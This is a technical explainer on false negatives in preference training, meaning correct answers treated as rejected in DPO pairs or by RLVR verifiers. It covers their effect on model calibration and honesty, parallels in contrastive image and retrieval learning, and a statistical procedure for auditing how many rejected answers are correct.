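# False Negatives in Contrastive Alignment and Their Effect on Honesty and Calibration

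## What a false negative is, and how preference training uses rejected answers

Contrastive alignment methods train a language model by comparing answers. For each question, the training data contain one preferred answer, which the model should become more likely to give, and at least one rejected answer, which it should become less likely to give. Some rejected answers are correct, or just as good as the preferred one, and these are called false negatives. They matter for honesty because training a model away from correct answers may distort both the probabilities it assigns to its answers and the confidence it expresses in words.

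A false negative can easily arise from a request like "Name a color of the rainbow". It has seven correct answers and infinitely many wrong ones, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues point out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models (models that score answers during training). Suppose a labeller has to choose between "Red" and "Green" and picks "Red". The resulting preference pair has "Red" as the chosen response and "Green" as the rejected one. The two answers are equally good, but the data format has no field for a tie, so training will lower "Green" relative to "Red".

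### From a pair to an update

A contrastive objective is a training loss that raises the score of one item relative to one or more others. The most widely known one for preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a way to train on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss can be written in three steps:

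$$g(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$m = \beta \log\frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma(m)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The first probability divided by the second is $g(y)$, the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since then. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point.

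The margin $m$ is how far the model has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, times $\beta$. If both colours start at probability 0.20, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If "Red" then rises to 0.40 and "Green" falls to 0.10, with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1\times(\log 2 - \log 0.5)\approx 0.139$ and the loss is about 0.626. The margin depends only on how the ratio of the two probabilities changes, so it can grow even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) noted this in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They also showed that DPO is the two-answer case of a loss modelled on InfoNCE, a standard objective in contrastive learning on images and text.

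Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. At the start every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight. The loss has no input for how much worse the rejected response is, so a dangerous falsehood gets the same initial weight as another colour of the rainbow.

Preference pairs can also be made without a labeller. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which always uses the human-written answer in the data as the preferred response and an answer the model generated in the previous round as the rejected one. The model's answer is therefore rejected even when it is correct.

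Reinforcement learning arrives at a similar comparison by another road. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, a verifier takes the place of the reward model: it is a program or model that marks an answer as correct or incorrect, often by comparing it with a reference answer stored in the data. A correct mark earns a fixed reward, anything else earns 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns the marks into updates. The model answers the same question several times, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

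$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a proof that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and without GRPO's usual cap on the size of updates, the gradient is a positively weighted average of the same winner-minus-loser differences that DPO uses. A verifier's mistake therefore acts much like a bad pair. Take eight answers, four of them correct, and a verifier that accepts only three of the four. The mean reward is 0.375. The accepted answers get an advantage of about +1.29, and the overlooked correct answer gets −0.77, exactly what the four wrong ones get. With an accurate verifier it would have had +1.

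### Worse is not the same as wrong

A false negative is an answer that training treats as bad although it is correct, or at least as good as the chosen one, by the standard the training is meant to teach. Rafailov and colleagues write of preferred and dispreferred completions, and a labeller who prefers one answer has not called the other false. Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and a labeller prefers an answer that shows the working and ends at 12 to one that says only "12". The bare "12" is a proper negative if the developers want to teach helpful explanation, but a false negative if they want to teach correct arithmetic. Because the count depends on the standard, anyone counting false negatives has to choose the standard first.

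The loss function, though, works the same way under either standard. Training can lower the probability of a correct but worse answer even if every label is right, and the cause of the drop makes little difference to anyone who later checks the model's confidence in its facts.

Some developers build such pairs on purpose. For the preference stage of the open reasoning model *Olmo 3* (2025), the team took 200,000 prompts and used answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters as the chosen responses and answers from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters as the rejected ones. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, on the intuition that an incorrect rejected response may provide a useful contrast. An answer is therefore labelled "rejected" because the smaller model wrote it. Even a very small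 model gets some easy questions right, so it would be surprising if none of the rejected answers were correct.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much false negatives hurt accuracy. From one set of 3,500 maths problems, they built four versions of the preference data, covering every combination of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected answers, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Before this training, the model scored about 71.1% on maths. All four trained models did better, scoring between 71.9% and 73.0%, and the conventional pairs, which prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, did best. Even pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one helped, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences in the quality of the reasoning. On science and technology questions outside the training domain, the two versions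 with incorrect rejected answers scored 57.26% and 57.09%, and the two with correct rejected answers scored 56.72% and 56.63%. These gaps are small and come from one model, but the results suggest that accuracy is a poor way to detect false negatives, because a developer could train on thousands of them and still see the benchmark score rise. Accuracy also measures only whether the answer is right, so the model's confidence could drift without changing the score.

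Label noise is a related but different problem. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models it as random flips, where each pair has some probability below one half of having its two answers in the wrong order. Swapping the answers in a flipped pair restores the right order, but swapping "Red" and "Green" only makes "Red" the false negative, because both answers are acceptable.

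### Four kinds, and what each could damage

A paraphrase of the chosen answer is usually the mildest kind of false negative, as when "Red is one of them" is rejected in favor of "Red". *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) identifies the extreme case, where the two responses are identical, as a problem for SPIN. The two growth factors are then equal whatever the parameters are, so the margin stays at 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. When the responses are only similar, training acts on the wording. The claim itself probably stays likely, and the main harm is to confidence measures that rely on the probability of one exact string.

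Paraphrases can do more harm when a verifier grades the answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied correct maths answers that a rule-based verifier had marked as wrong. The most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. Basic GRPO gives every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so it can penalise a page of sound reasoning because of a missing space.

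"Green" is a different valid answer, and training against it distorts how the model spreads probability over correct answers. The model may end up naming red every time. That is harmless for rainbows, but less so for a question with several defensible diagnoses or readings of a law, where a model that has learned to favour one could present it as the only one. Malik and colleagues built 102 prompts like the rainbow one to test reward models for this fault. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. It can therefore score some colours somewhat higher than others and still do well.

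Rejecting a correct answer that contains a hedge (wording that marks it as uncertain) can distort the confidence a model expresses. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) includes a response that names Gimli as the dwarf among the chief characters of *The Lord of the Rings*, but opens with a statement that the answer is not completely certain. If a preference pair ranks a plain "Gimli" above this response, the hedge is the only difference the model can learn from, because both answers make the same claim. Whether the rejected response is a false negative depends on how often the model gets the question right. If it is right three times in ten, the hedge is accurate and the hedged response is better. If it is always right, the hedge is a small flaw and the ranking is fair.

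A justified abstention, in which the model correctly says it does not know, is the kind of answer that fits least well into a scheme of right and wrong. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks who wrote the paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and the model falsely names Jacob Devlin. A preference pair that ranks this above "I'm not able to provide an answer" directly rewards making up an answer. A verifier that only compares answers with a reference causes a milder but probably far more common problem. It gives both the abstention and the false name a score of 0, so the model can only gain by guessing and may stop abstaining altogether.

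A pair is harder to judge when the chosen response is correct but comes from a person or a stronger model. The pair ranks the two texts correctly, but if the model in training could not have produced the answer reliably, it may also teach the model to assert things beyond its knowledge. Deciding which abstentions are justified therefore requires testing the particular model. Yang and colleagues sample, for example, ten answers to a question and count the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold.

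### Calibration and honesty

*CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. This confidence can be measured in two ways, and the results may differ. Answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to an answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its response, either as a figure ("about 90% confident") or in words ("I'm absolutely certain").

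An answer's probability can be a misleading measure of confidence when a question has several right answers. A model that names each of the seven colours equally often gives "Green" a probability of only 0.14, even though "Green" is always correct. Reading 0.14 as confidence would make the model look badly underconfident. Comparing probability with accuracy makes sense for questions with a single right answer in a fixed form, such as multiple choice, or after adding up the probabilities of all correct answers.

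The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that is correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. An invented example with 100 answers and three bins:

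| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15, but it doesn't show the direction of the error. This model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, average confidence is 0.69 and accuracy is 0.58, so the ECE falls to 0.11. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 58% confidence would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

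Calibration is only one part of honesty. An honest language model answers what it knows, admits what it does not know, and states confidence that matches its accuracy. Yang and colleagues define honesty by the first two and treat calibration as a finer-grained handling of the questions a model does know. Their honesty score compares a model before and after training by averaging two shares. The first, prudence, is the share of abstentions among the questions that the old model failed or declined and the new one still does not answer correctly. The second is, among the questions that the old model answered correctly, the share that the new one does not decline. A model that declines everything scores one half, and so does a model that never declines. The score does not include stated confidence, so an evaluator has to measure calibration separately.

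## How contrastive learning on images and text dealt with false negatives

A preference pair contains one rejected answer, whereas in contrastive learning on images, each training example comes with hundreds of negatives, usually unchecked. Researchers therefore ran into false negatives before DPO existed. Some corrected the loss for the number of false negatives they expected. Others, mainly in text retrieval, searched for the false negatives and removed or relabelled them.

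### One positive and many random negatives

The aim of this kind of training is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), so that images of similar things get similar numbers. The images have no labels. For an image $x$, called the anchor, the developer makes a positive $x^+$ by cropping or recolouring the same picture, and draws $N$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_N^-$ at random from the rest of the data. The loss for one anchor, as given by Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, is

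$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,x^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,x_i^-)}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two representations, defined as the cosine of the angle between them divided by a constant $t$, the temperature, so $s$ lies between $-1/t$ and $1/t$. The loss is low when the anchor is much more similar to its positive than to the negatives.

A random negative for a photo of a dog will sometimes be another photo of a dog. With ten equally common classes, each negative has a 10% chance of coming from the anchor's class, so about 26 of 256 negatives are false. The chance that all 256 are true negatives is about two in a trillion.

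These 26 also do damage out of proportion to their number. *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradient of a loss of this form for recommender systems and finds that the push against each negative is proportional to $e^{s}$, so training pushes a negative away harder the more it resembles the anchor. In an invented example with $t = 0.5$, $e^{s}$ is 5 for every image of the anchor's class and 1 for every other image. The false negatives are then 10% of the negatives but receive 36% of the total push.

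Chuang and colleagues tested the effect of false negatives on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos in ten classes. When they used the labels to draw negatives only from other classes, the resulting representations gave higher classification accuracy than those trained with random negatives. This method needs labels, so they looked for a loss that would come close to the same result without them.

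### The debiased contrastive loss

Let $\tau^+$ be the chance that a random image belongs to the anchor's class, and $\tau^- = 1-\tau^+$ the chance that it does not. The derivation starts by splitting the distribution $p$ of all images into a same-class part $p^+$ and an other-class part $p^-$:

$$p(x') = \tau^+ p^+(x') + \tau^- p^-(x')$$

True negatives come from $p^-$, which nobody can sample without labels. But the equation can be solved for it:

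$$p^-(x') = \frac{p(x') - \tau^+ p^+(x')}{\tau^-}$$

Both terms on the right can be estimated from samples. Random images are samples from $p$, and cropped or recoloured copies of the anchor stand in for samples from $p^+$.

Substituting this directly into the loss gives an expression with $N+1$ terms that also requires at least $N$ positives. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by letting the number of negatives grow without limit. The sum over negatives then becomes $N$ times an average, and the average over true negatives follows from the equation above:

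$$\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\bigl[e^{s}\bigr] = \frac{1}{\tau^-}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[e^{s}\bigr] - \tau^+\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[e^{s}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

In the invented example, the average of $e^{s}$ over random images is $0.1\times 5 + 0.9\times 1 = 1.4$. The correction gives $(1.4 - 0.1\times 5)/0.9 = 1$, which is the value for true negatives.

In practice both averages are estimates, from $N$ random images $u_i$ and $M$ positives $v_j$, and chance can make the difference negative. If the random images in one batch averaged only 0.45, the formula would give about −0.06. Multiplied by 256 negatives, that makes the whole denominator negative, and its logarithm is undefined. No similarity can be lower than $-1/t$, however, so the true average cannot be below $e^{-1/t}$, and Chuang and colleagues keep the estimate at or above that value:

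$$\hat g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{\tau^-}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)} - \tau^+\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_j)}\right),\; e^{-1/t}\right\}$$

$$\ell_{\text{debiased}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,x^+)} + N\hat g}$$

When $M=1$, the anchor's own positive serves as $v_1$, so the correction needs no extra data. The developer estimates $\tau^+$ or tries several values. The theory assumes that all classes are equally common, which makes a single value of $\tau^+$ correct for every anchor.

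The gains varied a good deal. On STL10, another image set, the debiased loss raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points over SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6%. Only about one random negative in a hundred is false there, so a smaller gain makes sense, although the baseline method was also different. For sentence representations, the debiased loss did better on four of six tasks. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.9% on product reviews, but fell from 76.8% to 76.2% on film reviews and from 89.8% to 89.1% on classifying questions by type. Sentences have no fixed set of classes, so any value of $\tau^+$ is a guess, which may partly explain these mixed results.

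### Hard negatives are the most useful and the most often false

Most random negatives are easy. An encoder soon learns to separate a dog from a lorry, and after that another lorry adds little. A hard negative is one that the encoder still places close to the anchor, such as a wolf. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, favour such negatives by changing the distribution they come from:

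$$q_\beta(x') \propto e^{\beta s(x,x')}\, p(x')$$

The constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) sets the hardness. At $\beta=0$ the draws are uniform, and larger values give more weight to images that resemble the anchor.

Hard sampling draws more false negatives because the images most similar to a dog are other dogs. In the invented example, false negatives make up 10% of the draws at $\beta=0$, 36% at $\beta=1$ and 74% at $\beta=2$. Robinson and colleagues therefore combine hard sampling with the subtraction from the debiased loss, which they apply to $q_\beta$ instead of $p$.

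To see whether the subtraction helps, they trained four encoders on STL10, using hard sampling, debiasing, both, or neither. Using both gave the highest accuracy, while hard sampling alone and debiasing alone improved on SimCLR by similar, smaller amounts. On tinyImageNet, another image set, SimCLR reached 53.4%, debiasing alone 53.7%, and hard sampling with debiasing 57.0%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the hard negatives.

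Sampling harder negatives by raising $\beta$ did not always improve accuracy, and a further experiment suggests why. The subtraction needs examples of the anchor's class, and a cropped copy of the anchor is a poor substitute for a different image from that class. When Robinson and colleagues used labels to supply real same-class images as positives, accuracy kept rising with $\beta$ until it levelled off. With cropped copies, a large $\beta$ lowered accuracy because the correction was too rough to cancel the many false negatives that hard sampling brought in. On sentences, they had to switch the correction off because it made training numerically unstable.

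### Passages that answer the question but have no label

Text retrieval is closer to language model training, because a passage may answer a question whether or not anyone has labelled it. A retriever encodes questions and passages, and returns the passages closest to the question. MS MARCO, one of the main training sets for retrieval, has 8.8 million passages and on average 1.1 labelled positives per question. False negatives are no problem if the negatives are random, because even if 100 passages answered a question, a random draw would pick one about once in 88,000 tries. They become a problem when developers mine hard negatives, usually by taking the passages that an existing retriever ranks highest, except the labelled positive.

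In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were positive or highly relevant. They then measured how such passages affect a retriever, using the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten and multiplied by 100. The retriever scored 33.32 with random negatives and 26.03 after they added mined hard negatives.

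To repair the data, they used a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together. They kept a mined passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored its relevance below 0.1. With these denoised negatives, the retriever scored 36.38. Mined negatives had lowered its score by seven points before filtering, and they raised it by three afterward. The unfiltered negatives did far more harm than Lee and colleagues saw in their DPO experiment on maths, where models improved even when every rejected answer was correct.

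The size of the harm depends on the set-up, though. *Condenser* (2021), a paper on pre-training for retrieval, reports that mined hard negatives improved its retrievers, including an ordinary BERT-based one, without any denoising. It attributes this to a better retriever finding better negatives. It also says that cross-encoder denoising takes thousands of times as much computation as mining. Avoiding the top-ranked negatives requires less computation than denoising. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples negatives ranked near the labelled positive and moderately similar to the question. These negatives are less often false and still informative.

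Some published estimates of the harm are less reliable than the RocketQA comparison. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), a survey of 35 papers, puts the loss from false negatives at 10–15% in difficult domains. This estimate is based partly on a comparison of RocketQA's final score with that of ANCE, an older system. But RocketQA's final version also used more negatives per question and extra training data, so its lead cannot be credited to denoising alone.

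### Relabelling with language models

More recent work uses language models to find false negatives. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini screen the hard negatives in seven retrieval training sets, then had the stronger GPT-4o recheck every example it flagged. By the counts they list, the share of examples with at least one false negative was 67% for MS MARCO (their text gives up to 56%), 33% for Natural Questions, 12% for the fact-checking set FEVER and 3% for SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers.

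The 67% is a share of questions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 70% that Qu and colleagues found among the passages a retriever ranked highest. Each MS MARCO question in this collection had 25 negatives, and most flagged examples in the seven sets contained only one false negative. This implies that very roughly 4–7% of all the MS MARCO negatives were false by GPT-4o's judgement.

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of using the flags, each time training the same small retriever, E5-base. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later used the same retriever and training sets, with an open model, Qwen3, as the judge. Qwen3 copies out any part of each passage that answers the question and ranks these excerpts. A negative ranked above the labelled positive becomes a positive. A negative that ranks lower but contains an answer is dropped, and one without an answer stays a negative.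 The scores below are averages over 16 test sets from the BEIR benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that relevant passages are ranked nearer the top.

| Treatment of flagged negatives | Judge | BEIR score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.508 |
| Discard the whole training example | GPT-4o | 0.506 |
| Drop only the flagged negatives | GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as positives | GPT-4o | 0.515 |
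| Relabel some, drop others | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.521 |
| Relabel some, drop others | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.501 |

Discarding whole examples did not help, probably because it also removed most of the MS MARCO questions and their good negatives. Relabelling false negatives worked better than dropping them, and the gain was largest on the seven test sets from domains outside the training data, where the score rose from 0.425 to 0.445. Choi and colleagues also list scores for relabelling alone, but on E5-base all 16 are identical to the scores Thakur and colleagues had reported for dropping the negatives flagged by GPT-4o-mini. That looks like a copying error, so the table omits the scores for relabelling alone.

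These gains are all small, and a weak judge turned the gain into a loss. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 relabelled 3.1 of every 10 negatives and dropped 3.9, while the 32-billion-parameter one relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. Yet the two models agreed with human readers to a similar degree. The smaller model scored 0.312 and the larger one 0.373 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.39 in a separate test. A developer who checks a judge only by its agreement with people could therefore easily miss that it will make the data worse.

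Some errors show how hard the judgement is. On a question about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o wrongly flagged a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as a correct answer. In another case, the label was wrong. On a question about when the premier ice hockey league was founded, one of the labelled positives gives 1997, the year a single team was established, while a passage among the negatives gives the right year, 1917.

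### Captions that fit more than one image

Image-caption data have the same problem. In MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, each caption counts as correct for only one image, although "A man with a tennis racket swings at a tennis ball" fits many of them. For *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) used five models to propose matches for about 1,300 captions and 1,300 images from the test data, and paid people to judge them. The original labels left out 78.9% of the captions that people accepted for an image and 86.2% of the images they accepted for a caption, so these correct matches were false negatives. The real rates may be higher, because people only saw matches that a model had proposed.

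After the correction, an image had on average 17.9 correct captions instead of 5, and a caption had 8.5 correct images instead of 1. Chun and colleagues then re-ranked 25 published models. The new ranking agreed only moderately with a common older one (a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 means the same order). They had also changed the scoring rule, so the new labels do not account for all of the difference. They corrected only the test data, so their work does not show how much a model would gain from training on the corrected matches. It does show that false negatives can distort evaluation as well as training, because a model gets no credit for retrieving a correct caption that is labeled as wrong.

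In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on training, using a correction to the loss instead of new labels. They trained on chest X-rays paired with sentences from radiology reports. Common findings such as an enlarged heart each appear in 10–25% of the reports, while many other findings are rare. A random negative is therefore often false for a sentence about an enlarged heart, but almost never for one about a rare kind of collapsed lung. The debiased loss uses the same value of $\tau^+$ for both. Wang and colleagues instead estimated a separate value for each sentence from the probability a language model gives its text, assuming that common findings are described in common wording.

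| Assumed chance that a negative is false | Classifying common findings (AUC, higher is better) | Median rank of the right match (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 115 |
| 0.05 for every sentence | 0.80 | 104 |
| 0.10 for every sentence | 0.85 | 111 |
| Estimated for each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. The constant of 0.10 worked well for the common findings, and the constant of 0.05 worked well for the retrieval task, which includes many rare findings. Only the separate estimates did well on both. In a control experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues made some classes rarer than others and used the true class frequencies in the correction. When the classes were uneven, this beat both constants they tried, one matching the rarer classes and the other matching the more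 common classes. When the classes were nearly equal, all three corrections gave similar accuracy.

### What carries over to language models

DPO is the two-answer case of a loss modelled on InfoNCE, but one obstacle to using the debiased loss on preference pairs is that each pair has only one negative. The correction adjusts an average over the negatives without identifying which are false. This works with 256 negatives, because about 26 are false in every batch. The single rejected answer in a preference pair is either a false negative or not, so subtracting a tenth of a false negative is wrong in both cases. Chuang and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{M}$, which gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate for a preference pair, where $N$ and $M$ are both 1.

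The findings on hard negatives probably carry over better. A developer who picks rejected answers because they closely resemble good ones, or because a reward model scores them highly, is mining hard negatives, and more of those answers are likely to be correct than in a random sample. Removing doubtful preference pairs corresponds to RocketQA's denoising, and correcting for label noise in DPO corresponds to the debiased loss. But the experiments on images and retrieval measured accuracy and ranking, so they cannot establish how false negatives affect a model's confidence.

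The assumption of a constant $\tau^+$ fits language models worst. If a developer follows SPIN and uses a random answer from the model as the rejected response, the chance that this answer is correct equals the model's accuracy on that question. The share of rejected answers that are false negatives is therefore 95% on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, and 5% on a question it gets right 5% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the average is 50%, and a correction set to 50% is wrong for every question. It weakens the training signal against rejected answers to the hard questions, nearly all of which are wrong, and leaves in place much of the signal against correct answers to the easy questions.

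For a language model, the right value also changes during training. As the model improves, it produces more correct answers, so more of the answers it is trained to avoid are false negatives. The share of dogs in an image collection, by contrast, stays the same however good the encoder becomes.

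## Estimating how many rejected answers are correct

The share of rejected answers that are correct varies with the question, the verifier and the model's skill, so a published figure can't replace a count on a developer's own data. Few developers can read every rejected answer, but reading a few hundred well-chosen ones is enough for a useful estimate.

### The audit step by step

1. Decide what counts as correct, and list where the rejected answers came from. Some may be in the data because they differ from a reference answer, some because a string matcher failed them, and some because they lost a comparison. A string matcher tends to fail correct answers in unexpected notation, whereas the loser of a comparison may be correct and merely less well written.
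2. Group the rejected answers by source and difficulty, and draw a random sample from each group. A simple measure of difficulty is how often the model gets the question right in several attempts.
3. Have two different judges (language models that mark answers) assess each sampled answer, without telling them that it comes from the rejected pile. Show the reference answer to only one of them.
4. Have a person review the answers on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree, including answers that both marked incorrect.
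5. Weight each group's result by the group's size in the full data, and report the total with an interval.

### From a sample to an interval

Suppose a person checks 200 rejected answers, drawn at random, and finds that 30 are correct. The estimate is 15%, but another 200 answers would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ the number of answers, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

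$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which here gives about 11% to 21%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but several answers to the same question are not. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored groups of eight answers to the same maths question and found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors within a group. At that level, eight answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. If correct answers cluster among the rejected to the same degree, 200 answers from only 25 questions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 7% to 29%. Taking the 200 answers from 200 different questions is better. Questions with many rejected answers then need more weight, or the estimate will describe the average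 question instead of the average rejected answer.

Judges make it possible to cover far more answers. In an invented example, two judges have marked 10,000 rejected answers, and a person has checked 100 from each group:

| Judges' marks | Answers | Correct among the 100 checked | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,500 | 95 | 1,425 |
| One correct, one incorrect | 1,000 | 40 | 400 |
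| Both incorrect | 7,500 | 4 | 300 |

The estimate is 2,125 correct answers, or 21%, with an interval of roughly 18% to 24%. A developer who counted only the answers that both judges passed would have estimated 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, where each correct answer the person finds represents 75 in the data. Further checking is therefore most useful in that group, even though nearly all the answers in it are wrong.

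It is tempting to let one judge mark everything and then correct the total for its known mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula from medical testing:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge marks correct, $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and $q_0$ is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Suppose a judge marks 39% of all rejected answers correct. Among the 200 answers that the person has checked, it marks correct 27 of the 30 correct ones and 51 of the 170 incorrect ones, so $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. The corrected share is $0.09/0.6 = 15\%$. The judge's figure is 2.6 times the corrected share because most of the answers are incorrect and the judge marks 30% of those correct.

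The corrected figure is still imprecise: the interval formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a range of about 4% to 26%, no matter how many answers the judge marks. The person's 200 labels alone gave a narrower range, 11% to 21%. With a judge this unreliable, the developer should report the hand count and use the judge only to sort answers. A much more accurate judge would narrow the interval.

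The judge's error rates also have to be measured on rejected answers, because correct answers that were rejected are harder to recognise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as a judge on four maths data sets. It recognised about 93% of all correct answers, but only 51% of the correct answers that a rule-based verifier had already failed. Error rates may not carry over between models either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the denominator of the formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by one model and 0.09 on answers by another. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

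### The TinyV audit

Xu and colleagues ran a large audit of this kind. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer over 250,000 maths problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 answers that had the requested format but failed the rule-based Prime Verifier. Two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then marked these answers again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of a random sample of 200 of these confirmed 199 of them (99.5%). The share of answers that both judges accepted varied by source and exceeded half for a set of Chinese school problems.

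The verifier rejected some correct answers because their wording, formatting or notation differed from the reference. For example, one answer said "odd" where the reference said "Any odd number of participants", another omitted the degree sign after 18.8, and a third gave 2/1 instead of 2:1.

The reviewers sampled only answers that both judges had accepted (the first row of the table above). The 99.5% therefore shows that the judges rarely accepted a wrong answer together, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers they missed, so the true share could be higher than 38.5%. It could also be lower under a stricter standard. Xu and colleagues treat 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7 and 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, but a developer who wants to teach exact answers would count both as wrong.

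### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Of the answers that the verifier rejected, 38.5% were correct. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected. Both have the same numerator, the number of correct answers rejected, but the first divides it by the number of rejected answers and the second by the number of correct answers.

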